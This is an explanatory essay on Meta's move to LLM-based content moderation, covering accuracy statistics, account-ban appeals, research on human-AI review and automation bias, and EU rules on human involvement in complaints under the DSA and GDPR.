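Decisions can improve by 13% on average and still get much worse for some users. Suppose 90% of the test posts are in English and 10% are in Amharic, and reviewers are wrong about 10% of posts in each language. If the software is wrong about 8% of the English posts and 15% of the Amharic ones, its overall error rate is 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 15% = 8.7%. That is 13% lower than the reviewers' rate, but Amharic speakers now face 50% more mistakes than before.

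The Oversight Board warned in 2024 that companies should not rely on combined tests in which English has too large a share. It had seen software fail because of local context. In one case, Meta's automated systems missed a Polish post that encouraged transgender people to kill themselves. The post showed a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with a caption about curtains that hang themselves.

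Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. This wider coverage doesn't show how accurately the systems apply the rules in each language. In a language where Meta had no reviewers, even a mediocre model could be a large improvement, but a comparison with human reviewers might leave that language out.

The software's performance may also vary between policy areas. If it makes 60% fewer mistakes on sexual solicitation but only 13% fewer overall, the improvement must be smaller in some other areas, assuming the tests are comparable. It might even be worse than people at recognising satire or judging threats. Meta says it will put AI first only when it has consistently beaten the company's existing systems in all its tests. That would protect users well if there were separate tests for each language and type of rule.

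Political bias would be especially hard to see in an average. MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta's Oversight Board says* (2026) summarises research on popular LLMs that the Oversight Board published in July 2026. The models refused to produce political criticism of repressive governments more than twice as often as criticism of more democratic ones. The research concerned what models write, and a model that refuses to write a joke about a dictator might still allow a user to post it. But a company that uses LLMs as moderators should test their moderation decisions for the same bias.

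### Results outside the tests

Meta's published data show no sudden drop in the accuracy of its removals since the change. In the third quarter of 2025, more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By mid-2026, the figures were around 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram. If LLMs had handled half of all review requests very badly, these figures would probably have fallen.

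The estimates can't show how much the LLMs helped, though, because they mix decisions by reviewers, LLMs and older software that removes posts without any review request. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) also combines errors by people and machines. The figures cover content, so they reveal little about wrongly disabled accounts.

A company can also reduce its mistakes by removing less content. Social Media Today makes this objection to Meta's 2025 results, noting that the company's own detection and action on bullying and harassment had dropped by 20%.

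As for harmful posts that stayed up, Meta credits LLMs with reducing the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. But Meta had announced in March that it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence too, and that its next reports would reflect this. Some of the fall could come from this change in measurement. If similar models both remove nudity and look for what remains, they may miss the same images in both tasks.

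### The case for replacing reviewers

Moderating content can be miserable work. Harrison Dupré recounts that Meta has outsourced some of it to Kenya, where its contractor Sama paid workers very little to screen some of the most disturbing material online. Former moderators have sued Facebook, saying the job gave them post-traumatic stress disorder.

This harm is often greatest with content where reviewers' judgement adds least. A reviewer who confirms that another video shows a murder may be traumatised without changing the decision. Automation can't spare everyone, because some people still have to label examples and audit the software. It also puts contractors out of work. Meta could instead have paid them more and limited what they saw. Even so, having far fewer people watch such videos is a benefit.

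Human reviewers are also inconsistent and make mistakes. Slashdot quotes a BBC report about a man banned from Instagram in 2025. The BBC understood that a human moderator had reviewed and upheld the ban, but Instagram later apologised and said the man had done nothing wrong.

Reviewers can be slow, too. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta removed the threats and disabled the account only after she complained to employees she knew, who had to raise her case twice. A user without such contacts would have had no way to get help. The Board thought vague guidance for reviewers could be one reason the threats went unnoticed. Software that examined every post might have caught them within minutes.

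Days after Meta's March announcement, the Board's leaders acknowledged these possible benefits in a statement, *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues). They listed fewer wrongful removals, better explanations, better moderation in neglected languages and less harm to reviewers. But they warned that the models still struggled with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They asked Meta to accept independent oversight, audit real decisions regularly, and publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

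### What staff and campaigners reported

In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had been a mess. According to Infobae, they said some moderation teams had shrunk to half or a third of their former size. They also said the software often misread context, especially outside English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. Because the software works so fast, each mistake reached more people. One employee told the Guardian that getting help with a complicated case was difficult even for people who knew someone at Meta.

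The employees were anonymous, and they have reason to dislike the software replacing their teams. They also mostly hear about cases that go wrong. But their account is compatible with Meta's average, because the software could do better on millions of routine posts and still do worse on the complicated ones that reach staff.

Figures from Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, point the same way but are hard to interpret. The group recorded 657 incidents in 44 countries in the first half of 2026, including 514 on Meta's platforms. It had recorded 210 on Meta's platforms in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose almost fivefold. (Comparing 657 with 210, as some news reports did, mixes in other companies.)

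The rise began before Meta announced its plan. The 2025 count was up from 81 in 2024, and a wave of restrictions on abortion and queer groups had started in October 2025, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The 2025 count covered account removals and severe restrictions affecting movements for gender, health and justice. It is comparable with the 2024 count only if the group used the same definition in both years. The count may also have risen because more people heard of the group and reported incidents.

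An entry on the list also doesn't prove that Meta made a mistake or that AI was responsible. The list has only a few hundred cases, while Meta estimated that it took more than 36 million wrongful actions on Facebook and 16 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. The list can show what kinds of groups are losing accounts, but not whether the overall error rate is rising.

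The group's appeals data is more troubling. Of 296 cases with a reported appeal, only 98 had a documented answer, and it is unknown whether a person wrote any of those answers. Some users may have received answers without telling the group, but two thirds is a large share of appeals to have no documented answer.

### Banned accounts and the last appeal

Camille Hanson and her husband run an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion over alleged fraud and deception. It rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. Notebookcheck, summarising a New York Times investigation, adds that Meta never told her which post had broken the rules.

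*Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (The Next Web, 2026) reports Meta's reply that its older tools had banned all five accounts in the investigation. If so, the cases are not evidence against the new LLMs. Similar mistakes happened before the March plan. In August 2025, *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts* (Woodrow, 2025) reported that the owner of a children's gym in California had lost his accounts during a campaign against predatory behaviour. Meta restored them only after a television station intervened.

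These cases do raise doubts about the appeals, whichever software imposed the bans. Meta says people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. The Next Web describes the appeals as automated, and more than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for human review. Users can't tell which description fits their case. A person might have looked at Hanson's appeal and approved the software's answer, or her appeal might never have reached a person.

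The Oversight Board considered account bans in its June 2026 decision on the journalist's case. It agreed with Meta that the threats justified a permanent ban. It had also received more than 750 eligible public comments, many from users who said they had lost accounts for reasons they did not understand. Some had their appeals rejected within moments. Because the case was a pilot, the Board offered guiding principles for the industry instead of formal recommendations.

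One principle is that an appeal is not effective if the same automated process reviews the same information. If software misreads a joke as a threat, running it again will probably produce the same answer. The Board wants users to be able to explain themselves in writing and companies to prioritise human review in edge cases, especially where a single violation can end an account. It does not ask for a person in every appeal, and it accepts that AI could help consider users' explanations. European Union law goes further by giving users a right to have a person involved.

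The Board also wants companies to tell users which rule they broke, what part automation played and how to appeal. It asks companies to publish how many accounts they disable and why. Outsiders would learn more from those figures than from complaints, but they would not learn how many bans were wrong.

### What improved, and what accuracy leaves alone

Moderation software clearly got better between 2020 and 2026. YouTube accepted more wrongful removals to avoid missing harmful videos, whereas Meta reports improvement on both. LLMs can use context that older classifiers ignored, and they can work in languages for which a company has few reviewers. YouTube's error rate is therefore a poor basis for predicting Meta's. But Meta compares software with people working without it, which doesn't show whether a person and a model together would do better. Experiments have tested that question.

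YouTube was more cautious about penalties than Meta. When it gave up human review, it also waived most strikes, so an uploader usually lost only one video to a mistaken removal. Someone Meta bans by mistake can lose a business, years of photographs and, in some cases, access to WhatsApp. Even if Meta's software is much more accurate, a rare mistaken ban may do more harm than many mistaken video removals.

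The timing of a suspension also matters. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Administrators could not get back in for several hours. According to Wallace, Meta first blamed unusually frequent activity, then its network security systems the next day. The suspension may have had nothing to do with the LLMs that review posts. Meta restored the account the same evening, but this could not give the organisers back the audience they had lost during the suspension.

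Brazilian President Lula's campaign accused Meta of limiting his reach before the October election. It also complained that automatic translation had turned a comment calling his opponent a "future prisoner" into "future president". Brazil's electoral court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally. Meta blamed technical errors and told the court that its safeguards included human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. Review that fast can correct a mistake while it still matters. A small shop that loses its account before Christmas might reasonably want the same, but Meta would have to hire many more reviewers to offer it to everyone.

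A user who tries again with human reviewers may get a better answer, whereas a single model tends to repeat its mistake whenever the same slang or symbol appears. One fault can therefore affect many posts, as in late 2025, when a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals. Engineers can also fix a fault in a single system everywhere at once, provided somebody notices it. In an earlier case, the Oversight Board found that software had removed a Brazilian post showing the symptoms of breast cancer. Meta improved the software, which helped send 2,500 more posts to human review instead of removing them automatically in one 30-day period in 2023.

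Accurate software doesn't help when the rule it applies is flawed. In September 2026, the Oversight Board called Meta's rules on AI deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell, 2026). Software that applied those rules perfectly would repeat their faults on every post.

The same is true of how strictly a company enforces its rules. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, studied nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after Meta loosened its moderation in January 2025, and found that violent threats had quadrupled (Japan Today, *Threats to U.S. lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation*, 2026). Meta responded that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025, which is a different measure. American politics also changed that winter, so the comparison can't prove that looser moderation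 caused the rise. If it did, the cause was a decision by Meta's leaders about what to tolerate, and replacing a reviewer with a more accurate model would not have reversed that decision.

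## Does adding a human reviewer improve the decision?

A human reviewer can correct software's mistakes, but can also overrule it when it is right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that each measured people alone, software alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

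The tasks had little in common, so the researchers put every result on one scale, Hedges' g:

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores.

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Combination compared with | All results | Software better alone | People better alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.54 | 0.46 |
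| People alone | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Software alone | 0.30 (could be chance) | −0.53 | 2.20 |

The first row gives the main result, but the last row is more relevant to a platform that already uses software and is considering adding reviewers. Adding people helped greatly where they were better at the task than the software, but did harm where the software was better, which was the case in two thirds of the results. If Meta is right that its models now make fewer mistakes than its reviewers, this pattern suggests that having those reviewers check every decision would make the decisions worse.

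### Overruling software in the wrong cases

One team in the meta-analysis gave people the same interface and equally accurate software (73%) for different tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the software, which was worse than the software alone. People identifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the software. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

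When the answer is yes or no, a reviewer who overrules the software improves accuracy only by being right in more than half of those cases, because each wrong reversal replaces a correct answer with a mistake. The people judging hotel reviews could have lost four percentage points of accuracy by overruling the software on 20 of every 100 reviews, fixing eight mistakes and introducing 12.

That sum gives every mistake equal weight. A reviewer who stops eight people from wrongly losing their accounts but leaves up 12 mildly rude comments has probably done some good. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that including people may be worthwhile if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even where software is more accurate on average.

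Combinations of people and software did worse when the task was to choose among options (−0.27) than when it was to create something, such as a text or an image (0.19, which could be chance). Moderation is nearly always a choice among options. Showing people the software's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

All of these experiments needed a way to score the answers, so the meta-analysis applies to content decisions only where somebody has already settled what counts as right. It is relevant to whether a video shows a bare breast, and to whether reviewers apply a detailed policy as its writers intended, but it can't show what the policy should be. The results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor forecast for any particular platform.

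Most of the software in those experiments was older than today's LLMs. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis in *AutoAnalysis* with 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most researchers still don't test the AI by itself. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the authors checked only small samples. Still, the two analyses share almost no studies and reach the same conclusion, so better models have evidently not solved the problem. They may make it more common, since AI alone will outperform people on more tasks.

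### Accepting the software's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested for it in 450 people in Germany, who had to report illegal posts in a mock social media feed and choose the law each post broke. An AI assistant gave one group a single suggestion with a reason, and gave another group arguments for and against several laws. A third group had no help. Each person with an assistant received good advice on one illegal post and bad advice on another.

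When the advice was bad, 46% of people who saw a single suggestion chose the right law, compared with 74% of those who saw the arguments. When the advice was good, the figures were 87% and 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Suggestions that were nearly right were the most harmful, while people found irrelevant ones easier to reject.

If both gaps are real, showing the arguments gives better results when the software is wrong more than about one time in seven. But by the same figures, software that was wrong less than about one time in five would have done better on its own than either group. These were ordinary users, so trained moderators might well do better. The arguments also did not make people's proposed penalties milder. When the software pointed to an overly broad law, 92% of those who saw arguments chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 82% of the others,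 though this too could be chance.

Other studies find the same weakness in cases where the software is unsure, which are the ones platforms would most want people to check. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people a model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17 points where the model was right but did not significantly raise it where the model was wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that a partial remedy in fact-checking was to show people the evidence the software had found but not its verdict. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 79% where the software was right and did not fall where it was wrong.

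Laboratory studies may overstate how alert people are at work. In the German experiment, the assistant was wrong about half of the illegal posts. A moderator whose software is right 95% of the time has much less reason to keep checking it.

### Eighteen seconds a post

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues timed 25 professional moderators at Snapchat on 2,400 posts each (*Explainability and Hate Speech*, 2024). The moderators took about 18 seconds a post, a rate of about 1,600 posts in eight hours without a break. The people in the German experiment took three to four minutes on a typical report, partly because they had to write out their reasons.

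Explanations that highlighted whom a post attacked and which words did so made the moderators 7.4% faster without changing their accuracy. A general statement of the rule did not affect their speed, and most said they looked at it only when in doubt. About a tenth of the posts were hateful but had wrong explanations, and another tenth broke no rule. The moderators judged these posts about as accurately as they did without explanations, so experience may protect against automation bias. However, the researchers had edited the explanations by hand, which made them better than what models could produce at the time.

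None of this evidence measures fatigue very well. Participants in the German study saw 12 posts in about 15 minutes, whereas a moderator may see hundreds in a shift, many of them distressing. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, says that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule (Hindi, 2025, in *Green*).

An earlier experiment avoided the time limit by having people judge the software instead of each post. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) asked 240 online workers to choose keywords that marked comments on which a toxicity model could be trusted. The model then acted only on comments containing those words. One good choice was "you", because the model was good at distinguishing personal attacks from ordinary uses of the word.

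The model's flags were right more often with these rules than without them. On Wikipedia comments like those in its training data, the model with the rules also did better than flagging every comment that contained a chosen keyword. It did not do better on Reddit comments, which were less like the training data. LLMs have since replaced models of this kind in much moderation work, but deciding in advance where to trust the software still makes sense. It takes much less labour than checking each item, though people have to check again when the material changes.

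### Overseers who ignored the advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers would stop an AI from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers or decided how much money to return to a lender, and the professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

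About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told people which AI they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference. The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, though they didn't follow either very closely. Even when an AI rated one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Without an AI, they favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians.

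Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow software, rather than automation bias. Both AIs were accurate enough that most participants would have earned more by following either one every time. Although the generic AI had only a weak influence on participants' decisions, its prejudice was still enough to reverse the direction of the gender bias.

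A University of Washington study found much stronger imitation. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, 528 Americans choosing among job candidates mirrored the AI's racial bias even when it was moderate. The European participants' professional experience, or the warning, may partly explain the difference. Finding out whether a particular group of reviewers trusts software too much or too little requires testing that group.

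### Two reviewers, opposite answers

Reviewers also disagree with one another. In May 2023 a Pakistani news outlet posted a video of a politician telling parliament that things would not improve until "50 generals, 50 politicians, 50 judges, 50 bureaucrats are hanged", a line quoted in Meta's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024). Meta's software flagged the post 45 times in three months. One human reviewer found that the post broke the rule against inciting violence, and another found that it did not.

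The outlet was on a list of accounts that get extra checks, so the post went to Meta's policy and subject experts, who left it up. The Oversight Board agreed with them. It reasoned that the outlet was reporting the news and that the politician, who counted himself among those to be sacrificed, was speaking figuratively.

A single case can't show how often reviewers disagree, especially one that Meta referred to the Board because it was hard. But some disagreement is inevitable. If two reviewers are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and make their mistakes independently, they will disagree on 18% of items. Sending those items to a third person would catch most mistakes, because both reviewers would be wrong on only 1% of items. If the post about the speech had come from most other accounts, the decision would presumably have depended on which reviewer saw it.

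Two reviewers can also agree and be wrong. In another case before the Oversight Board, both had removed a post that Meta's exception for news reporting allowed. Meta could not explain why, because moderators do not have to record their reasons. It also said it prefers reviewers not to infer what a user intended, and removes posts when the intention is unclear, to reduce subjectivity and bias. This is a sensible way to get thousands of people to decide alike, but it takes away much of the contextual judgement that people are supposed to add, so a reviewer who works this way has little advantage over software.

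### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green thinks requiring a human check can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 such policies and found that people mostly can't do the job the policies give them. As a result, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms seem legitimate without fixing them. The public gets a false sense of security, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person operating the system instead of the agency that bought it or the company that built it.

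His argument is about governments, but it fits some of the school libraries well. In New Braunfels, the district formally made every final decision, although it is unclear whether anyone read the books. The argument fits less well where reviewers clearly change outcomes, as in Mason City, where they put back three of the books that ChatGPT had flagged.

Defenders of human oversight accept much of the evidence against it. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine reported an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked. But the researchers also pointed to British child welfare experts who had corrected bad algorithmic advice. They concluded that the law should require tests of whether oversight works.

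Green also wants evidence, and proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show that any human oversight it relies on is effective. The two positions differ on what should happen when the oversight fails that test. Green's approach implies that the agency should not use the algorithm, while the reply is that it should first try to design better review. Doing without the software is easy for a school but impossible for a platform with billions of posts. The platform could still stop its software from imposing the most serious penalties.

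### What better review would involve

The most promising change is to give people only the cases where they are likely to do better than the software. In an image-sorting experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues describe, a model estimated how well a person would classify each image. It kept those on which it was more confident in itself and passed on the rest. People alone scored 67% and the model alone 75%, but together they scored 84%. These invented numbers show how that can happen:

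| Correct answers | 60 images the model keeps | 40 images it passes on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 54 | 21 | 75 |
| Person alone | 37 | 30 | 67 |
| Work divided | 54 | 30 | 84 |

The person is worse than the model overall but better on the 40 images that are hard for the model. This advantage may be smaller in moderation. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found that the same choices between hateful posts were hard for both people and reasoning models. A model's effort could therefore help identify difficult cases, but reviewers may find those cases just as difficult. A platform should send reviewers cases where they have information the software lacks, such as local slang or the uploader's explanation, and not simply cases where the software's confidence is low.

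Reviewers could also give their own answer before they see the software's. Their agreement would then be evidence that the software was right, whereas reviewers who have already seen its answer may simply defer to it. The fact-checking study supports hiding the software's answer, but it is weaker evidence for having reviewers answer first. Someone also has to decide what happens when the two answers differ, and the method saves no labour because the reviewer has to examine every case properly.

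Reviewers need more than a few seconds to assess a speech in parliament, and they need the authority to act on what they find. In interviews, the Joint Research Centre's participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI and for feedback on how their decisions turned out. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends both, along with continuous monitoring of the results.

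A platform could measure those results fairly cheaply. It could send a random sample of posts to the software alone, to reviewers who can't see the software's answer, and to reviewers who can, then compare their decisions with a separate expert panel's judgments of the same posts. If the reviewers who saw the answer did worse than the software, the platform would know that its human check was making decisions worse. It should count wrongful removals and missed violations separately.

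### When there is no agreed right answer

Even this test depends on the panel. Calabrese and colleagues assume that a policy gives each post one correct answer. That is reasonable when a company has to decide whether to remove a post, but harder to defend when the question is what people ought to find offensive.

*ComplLLM* (2026) asked 232 people to judge whether conversations with chatbots were toxic. Everyone saw how one group of annotators, Asian millennial women with university degrees, had judged the conversation. Adding a strong model's prediction did not improve accuracy, which was 48% with the prediction and 50% without it. Pointing out features of the conversation that the group might have missed raised accuracy to 61%.

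But "accuracy" here meant agreement with the majority of all annotators, so if only the women recognised an insult, the study counted them as wrong. Helping reviewers predict the majority's view would make such insults easier to overlook.

The hiring and lending experiment raises a similar problem. In tests on the applicants' data, the generic AI's predictions were about 91% to 92% accurate, compared with 84.5% for the fair AI. An employer who cared only about accuracy would choose the generic AI, which discriminates. The researchers preferred the fair AI for a moral reason, and no further measurement of the applicants' performance could show whether they were right.

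Even without an agreed right answer, a platform can check whether reviewers treat similar posts alike, whether they are harsher on some groups, and whether an uploader's explanation ever changes their minds. It can also require reviewers to give reasons in contested cases. The two reviewers who disagreed about the Pakistani speech recorded only their decisions. The Oversight Board explained why it considered the speech figurative, so someone who thinks it was dangerous can dispute the Board's reasoning.

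## The European right to have a person involved in an appeal

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 European Union law that governs online services, requires a platform that removes a post to give the user its reasons, even if its reviewers recorded only a verdict. The DSA lets software make the first decision alone, but if the user complains, the platform can't leave the decision on the complaint entirely to software.

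### From a removal notice to a court

Suppose the midwife who made the breastfeeding video lives in Lisbon, and a platform's software removes it for nudity. The platform must send her a statement of reasons that includes the rule she allegedly broke, the facts behind the decision, whether software found the video or decided to remove it, and how she can challenge the removal.

She then has six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. The platform must restore the video if her complaint shows that it broke no rule. The same right applies when a platform makes a post harder to find, stops it earning money or closes an account. People who report a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up.

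If the platform rejects the midwife's complaint, or if she would rather not make one, she can go to an outside dispute body that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. The platform pays for this and must deal with the body in good faith, but it doesn't have to follow the ruling. Paddy Leerssen, who studies the DSA at the University of Amsterdam, told Tech Policy Press (2025) that such a ruling can be seen as advisory. The midwife can also sue for a binding court order at any stage, but few people would do that over one video.

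All of this depends on the statement of reasons, because a user who doesn't know which post broke which rule has nothing to dispute. According to *Letter to Meta* (2026), a demand from the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, Meta deleted many Instagram accounts without explanation. It told other users only that they had broken rules on, for example, "account integrity", without identifying the post. Meta told Camille Hanson, the English teacher in Portugal, that she could not request another review. The DSA requires platforms to tell users about the outside bodies when their complaints fail. News reports don't reproduce Meta's whole message to Hanson, so the rest of it may have mentioned them.

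### What Article 20(6) requires

Article 20(6), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires platforms to decide complaints under the "supervision" of suitably qualified staff and "not solely" by automated means. Most people would take this to mean that a person helps decide every complaint.

In *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement*, Griffin and Stallman (2024) defend a looser reading. They argue that "supervision" leaves room for a higher-level role for people. They note that recital 58, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law's purpose, uses "subject to human review" to describe complaint systems rather than individual complaints. On this reading, a platform could let software answer most complaints while experts examined representative samples and corrected the software.

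The looser reading fits the word "supervision" well but "not solely" poorly. Article 20(6) covers the decisions described in Article 20(5), each of which answers one user's complaint. If software wrote the answer and nobody looked at it, that decision would seem to rest solely on automated means, however well experts supervised the system. A recital can help interpret an article but can't override it, so the stricter reading probably fits the text better.

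But even the stricter reading may not require much. The DSA does not define "appropriately qualified" or set a minimum time for reviewing a complaint. It also does not require reviewers to reach their own answer before seeing the software's, a step that might reduce automation bias. Griffin and Stallman note that the largest platforms must publish some information about their moderators, but that the DSA has almost no rules on moderators' pay, training or working conditions. A platform might satisfy Article 20(6) by having a person spend a few seconds confirming the software's answer, without improving its decisions.

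### Why people come in at the appeal

There are far fewer complaints than decisions. Griffin and Stallman cite a three-month period in which YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments. The Snapchat moderators in the timing experiment spent 18 seconds on each item. At that pace, checking just the comments, most of which were presumably spam, would take about 12,000 people working full time.

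A complaint also suggests that something went wrong, and it can contain facts that the software didn't have. The midwife can explain that her video is a lesson and that hospitals recommend it, but the video stays offline while she waits.

Meta's users in Europe have had trouble supplying such facts. In October 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, preliminarily found that people appealing on Facebook and Instagram could not explain why they were appealing or add evidence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Meta has promised to add a text box and let users attach up to three files. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made this promise legally binding and gave Meta four months to carry it out. Until Meta does so, a person reviewing an appeal may have little more information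 than the software had.

Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that Martha Dimitratou, who runs Repro Uncensored, wants Meta to explain who will examine the new evidence and what part automation will play. The Commission said that accepting the promises did not mean it had found Meta's reporting system fully lawful.

### The older right in data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, contains an older and broader right. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right covers the original decision, whereas Article 20(6) of the DSA covers only the answer to a complaint. However, the DSA's complaint rules apply both to losing an account that supports a family business, which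 would surely meet the GDPR's threshold, and to losing one comment, which probably would not.

Article 22 has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that another law permits with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, people can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. The DSA can be seen as a law that permits automated moderation, with its complaint system as the safeguard. If so, Article 22 adds little to the midwife's rights.

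In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily when deciding whether to lend. A platform whose reviewers nearly always follow a classifier's score could face the same argument.

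Article 22 still applies in its original form, but it may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting it as part of a package to simplify digital law. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, an early compromise text among the member states dropped that change. The member states settled their negotiating position on the whole package in October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament's position in February. The Parliament and the member states must then negotiate.

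### Human moderators in the rules on children

In its 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, the Commission recommends that platforms used by children supplement automated moderation with human review, and that they train and staff their moderation teams properly. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them as a benchmark when it assesses whether a platform protects children well enough.

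Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, leaves services more freedom in its codes on illegal content and protecting children. The codes expect large or risky services to set targets for the speed and accuracy of moderation and to have enough trained moderators, but services choose their own mix of people and software. But Ofcom does expect people to check an appropriate proportion of the matches made by software that compares uploads with known child abuse images. When an appeal shows that a service wrongly judged a post to be illegal, the service should also stop its software from removing the same post again.

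Neither set of rules gives a child the right to have a person make the decision. Both use people to keep the system accurate, much as Griffin and Stallman recommend. This may help children more than a right to complain does, because it can protect those who never complain.

### What happens when users complain

In the first two years of the DSA's complaint rules, users challenged about 165 million decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The rate may be rising. Maynard calculated a rate of 39% for the second half of 2025 from the largest platforms' own reports, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*.

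The rate varies widely between companies. TikTok reversed 46% of the decisions that users challenged, YouTube about 10% and the clothing marketplace SHEIN 94%. A low rate could mean that a platform makes few mistakes or that it rarely admits them. YouTube also imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for plainly unfounded complaints. The DSA allows such suspensions to stop abuse of the system, but they may have made some people with good cases more reluctant to complain.

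In almost every case, the reviewer checked whether the platform had followed its own policy. The Commission reports that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms, and the rest dealt with content reported as illegal. If a platform bans all bare breasts, the midwife can win by showing that her video contains none or fits an exception, but she can't use a complaint to change the policy.

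As with YouTube's appeals in 2020, the overturn rate is a poor guide to how often the software is wrong. Suppose software removes 1,000 posts and 100 of the removals are mistakes. If 20% of the wronged users complain and 4% of the others do, the platform receives 20 justified complaints and 36 unjustified ones. A perfect reviewer would reverse 20 of these 56 decisions, and the other 80 mistakes would stand because no one complained about them. The overturn rate would be 36%, although the software was wrong in only 10% of its removals.

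Children are probably among those least likely to complain. A thirteen-year-old may not understand the notice, may have lied about her age to open the account, or may not want her parents to see the post. The published totals don't separate children from adults, so it is unclear how many children complain. Children also have no right to challenge many of the decisions that affect them. If a platform restricts the midwife's video to adults, she can challenge the restriction because she uploaded it, but the sixteen-year-old mother who wanted to watch it gets no notice and has no equivalent right.

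### Appeals Centre Europe and the missing posts

Very few disputes reach an outside body. Maynard counts 14,989 in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that the platforms had decided themselves. A grant from a trust linked to Meta's Oversight Board helped set up Appeals Centre Europe, one of the busiest of these bodies. Its *Transparency Report* says it received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, of which about 12,400 were within its remit and contained enough information.

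| Who decided | Decisions | Share against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms, over two years | About 165 million | 30% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, after seeing the content | 2,907 | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, without the content | 7,378 | 100%, by default |

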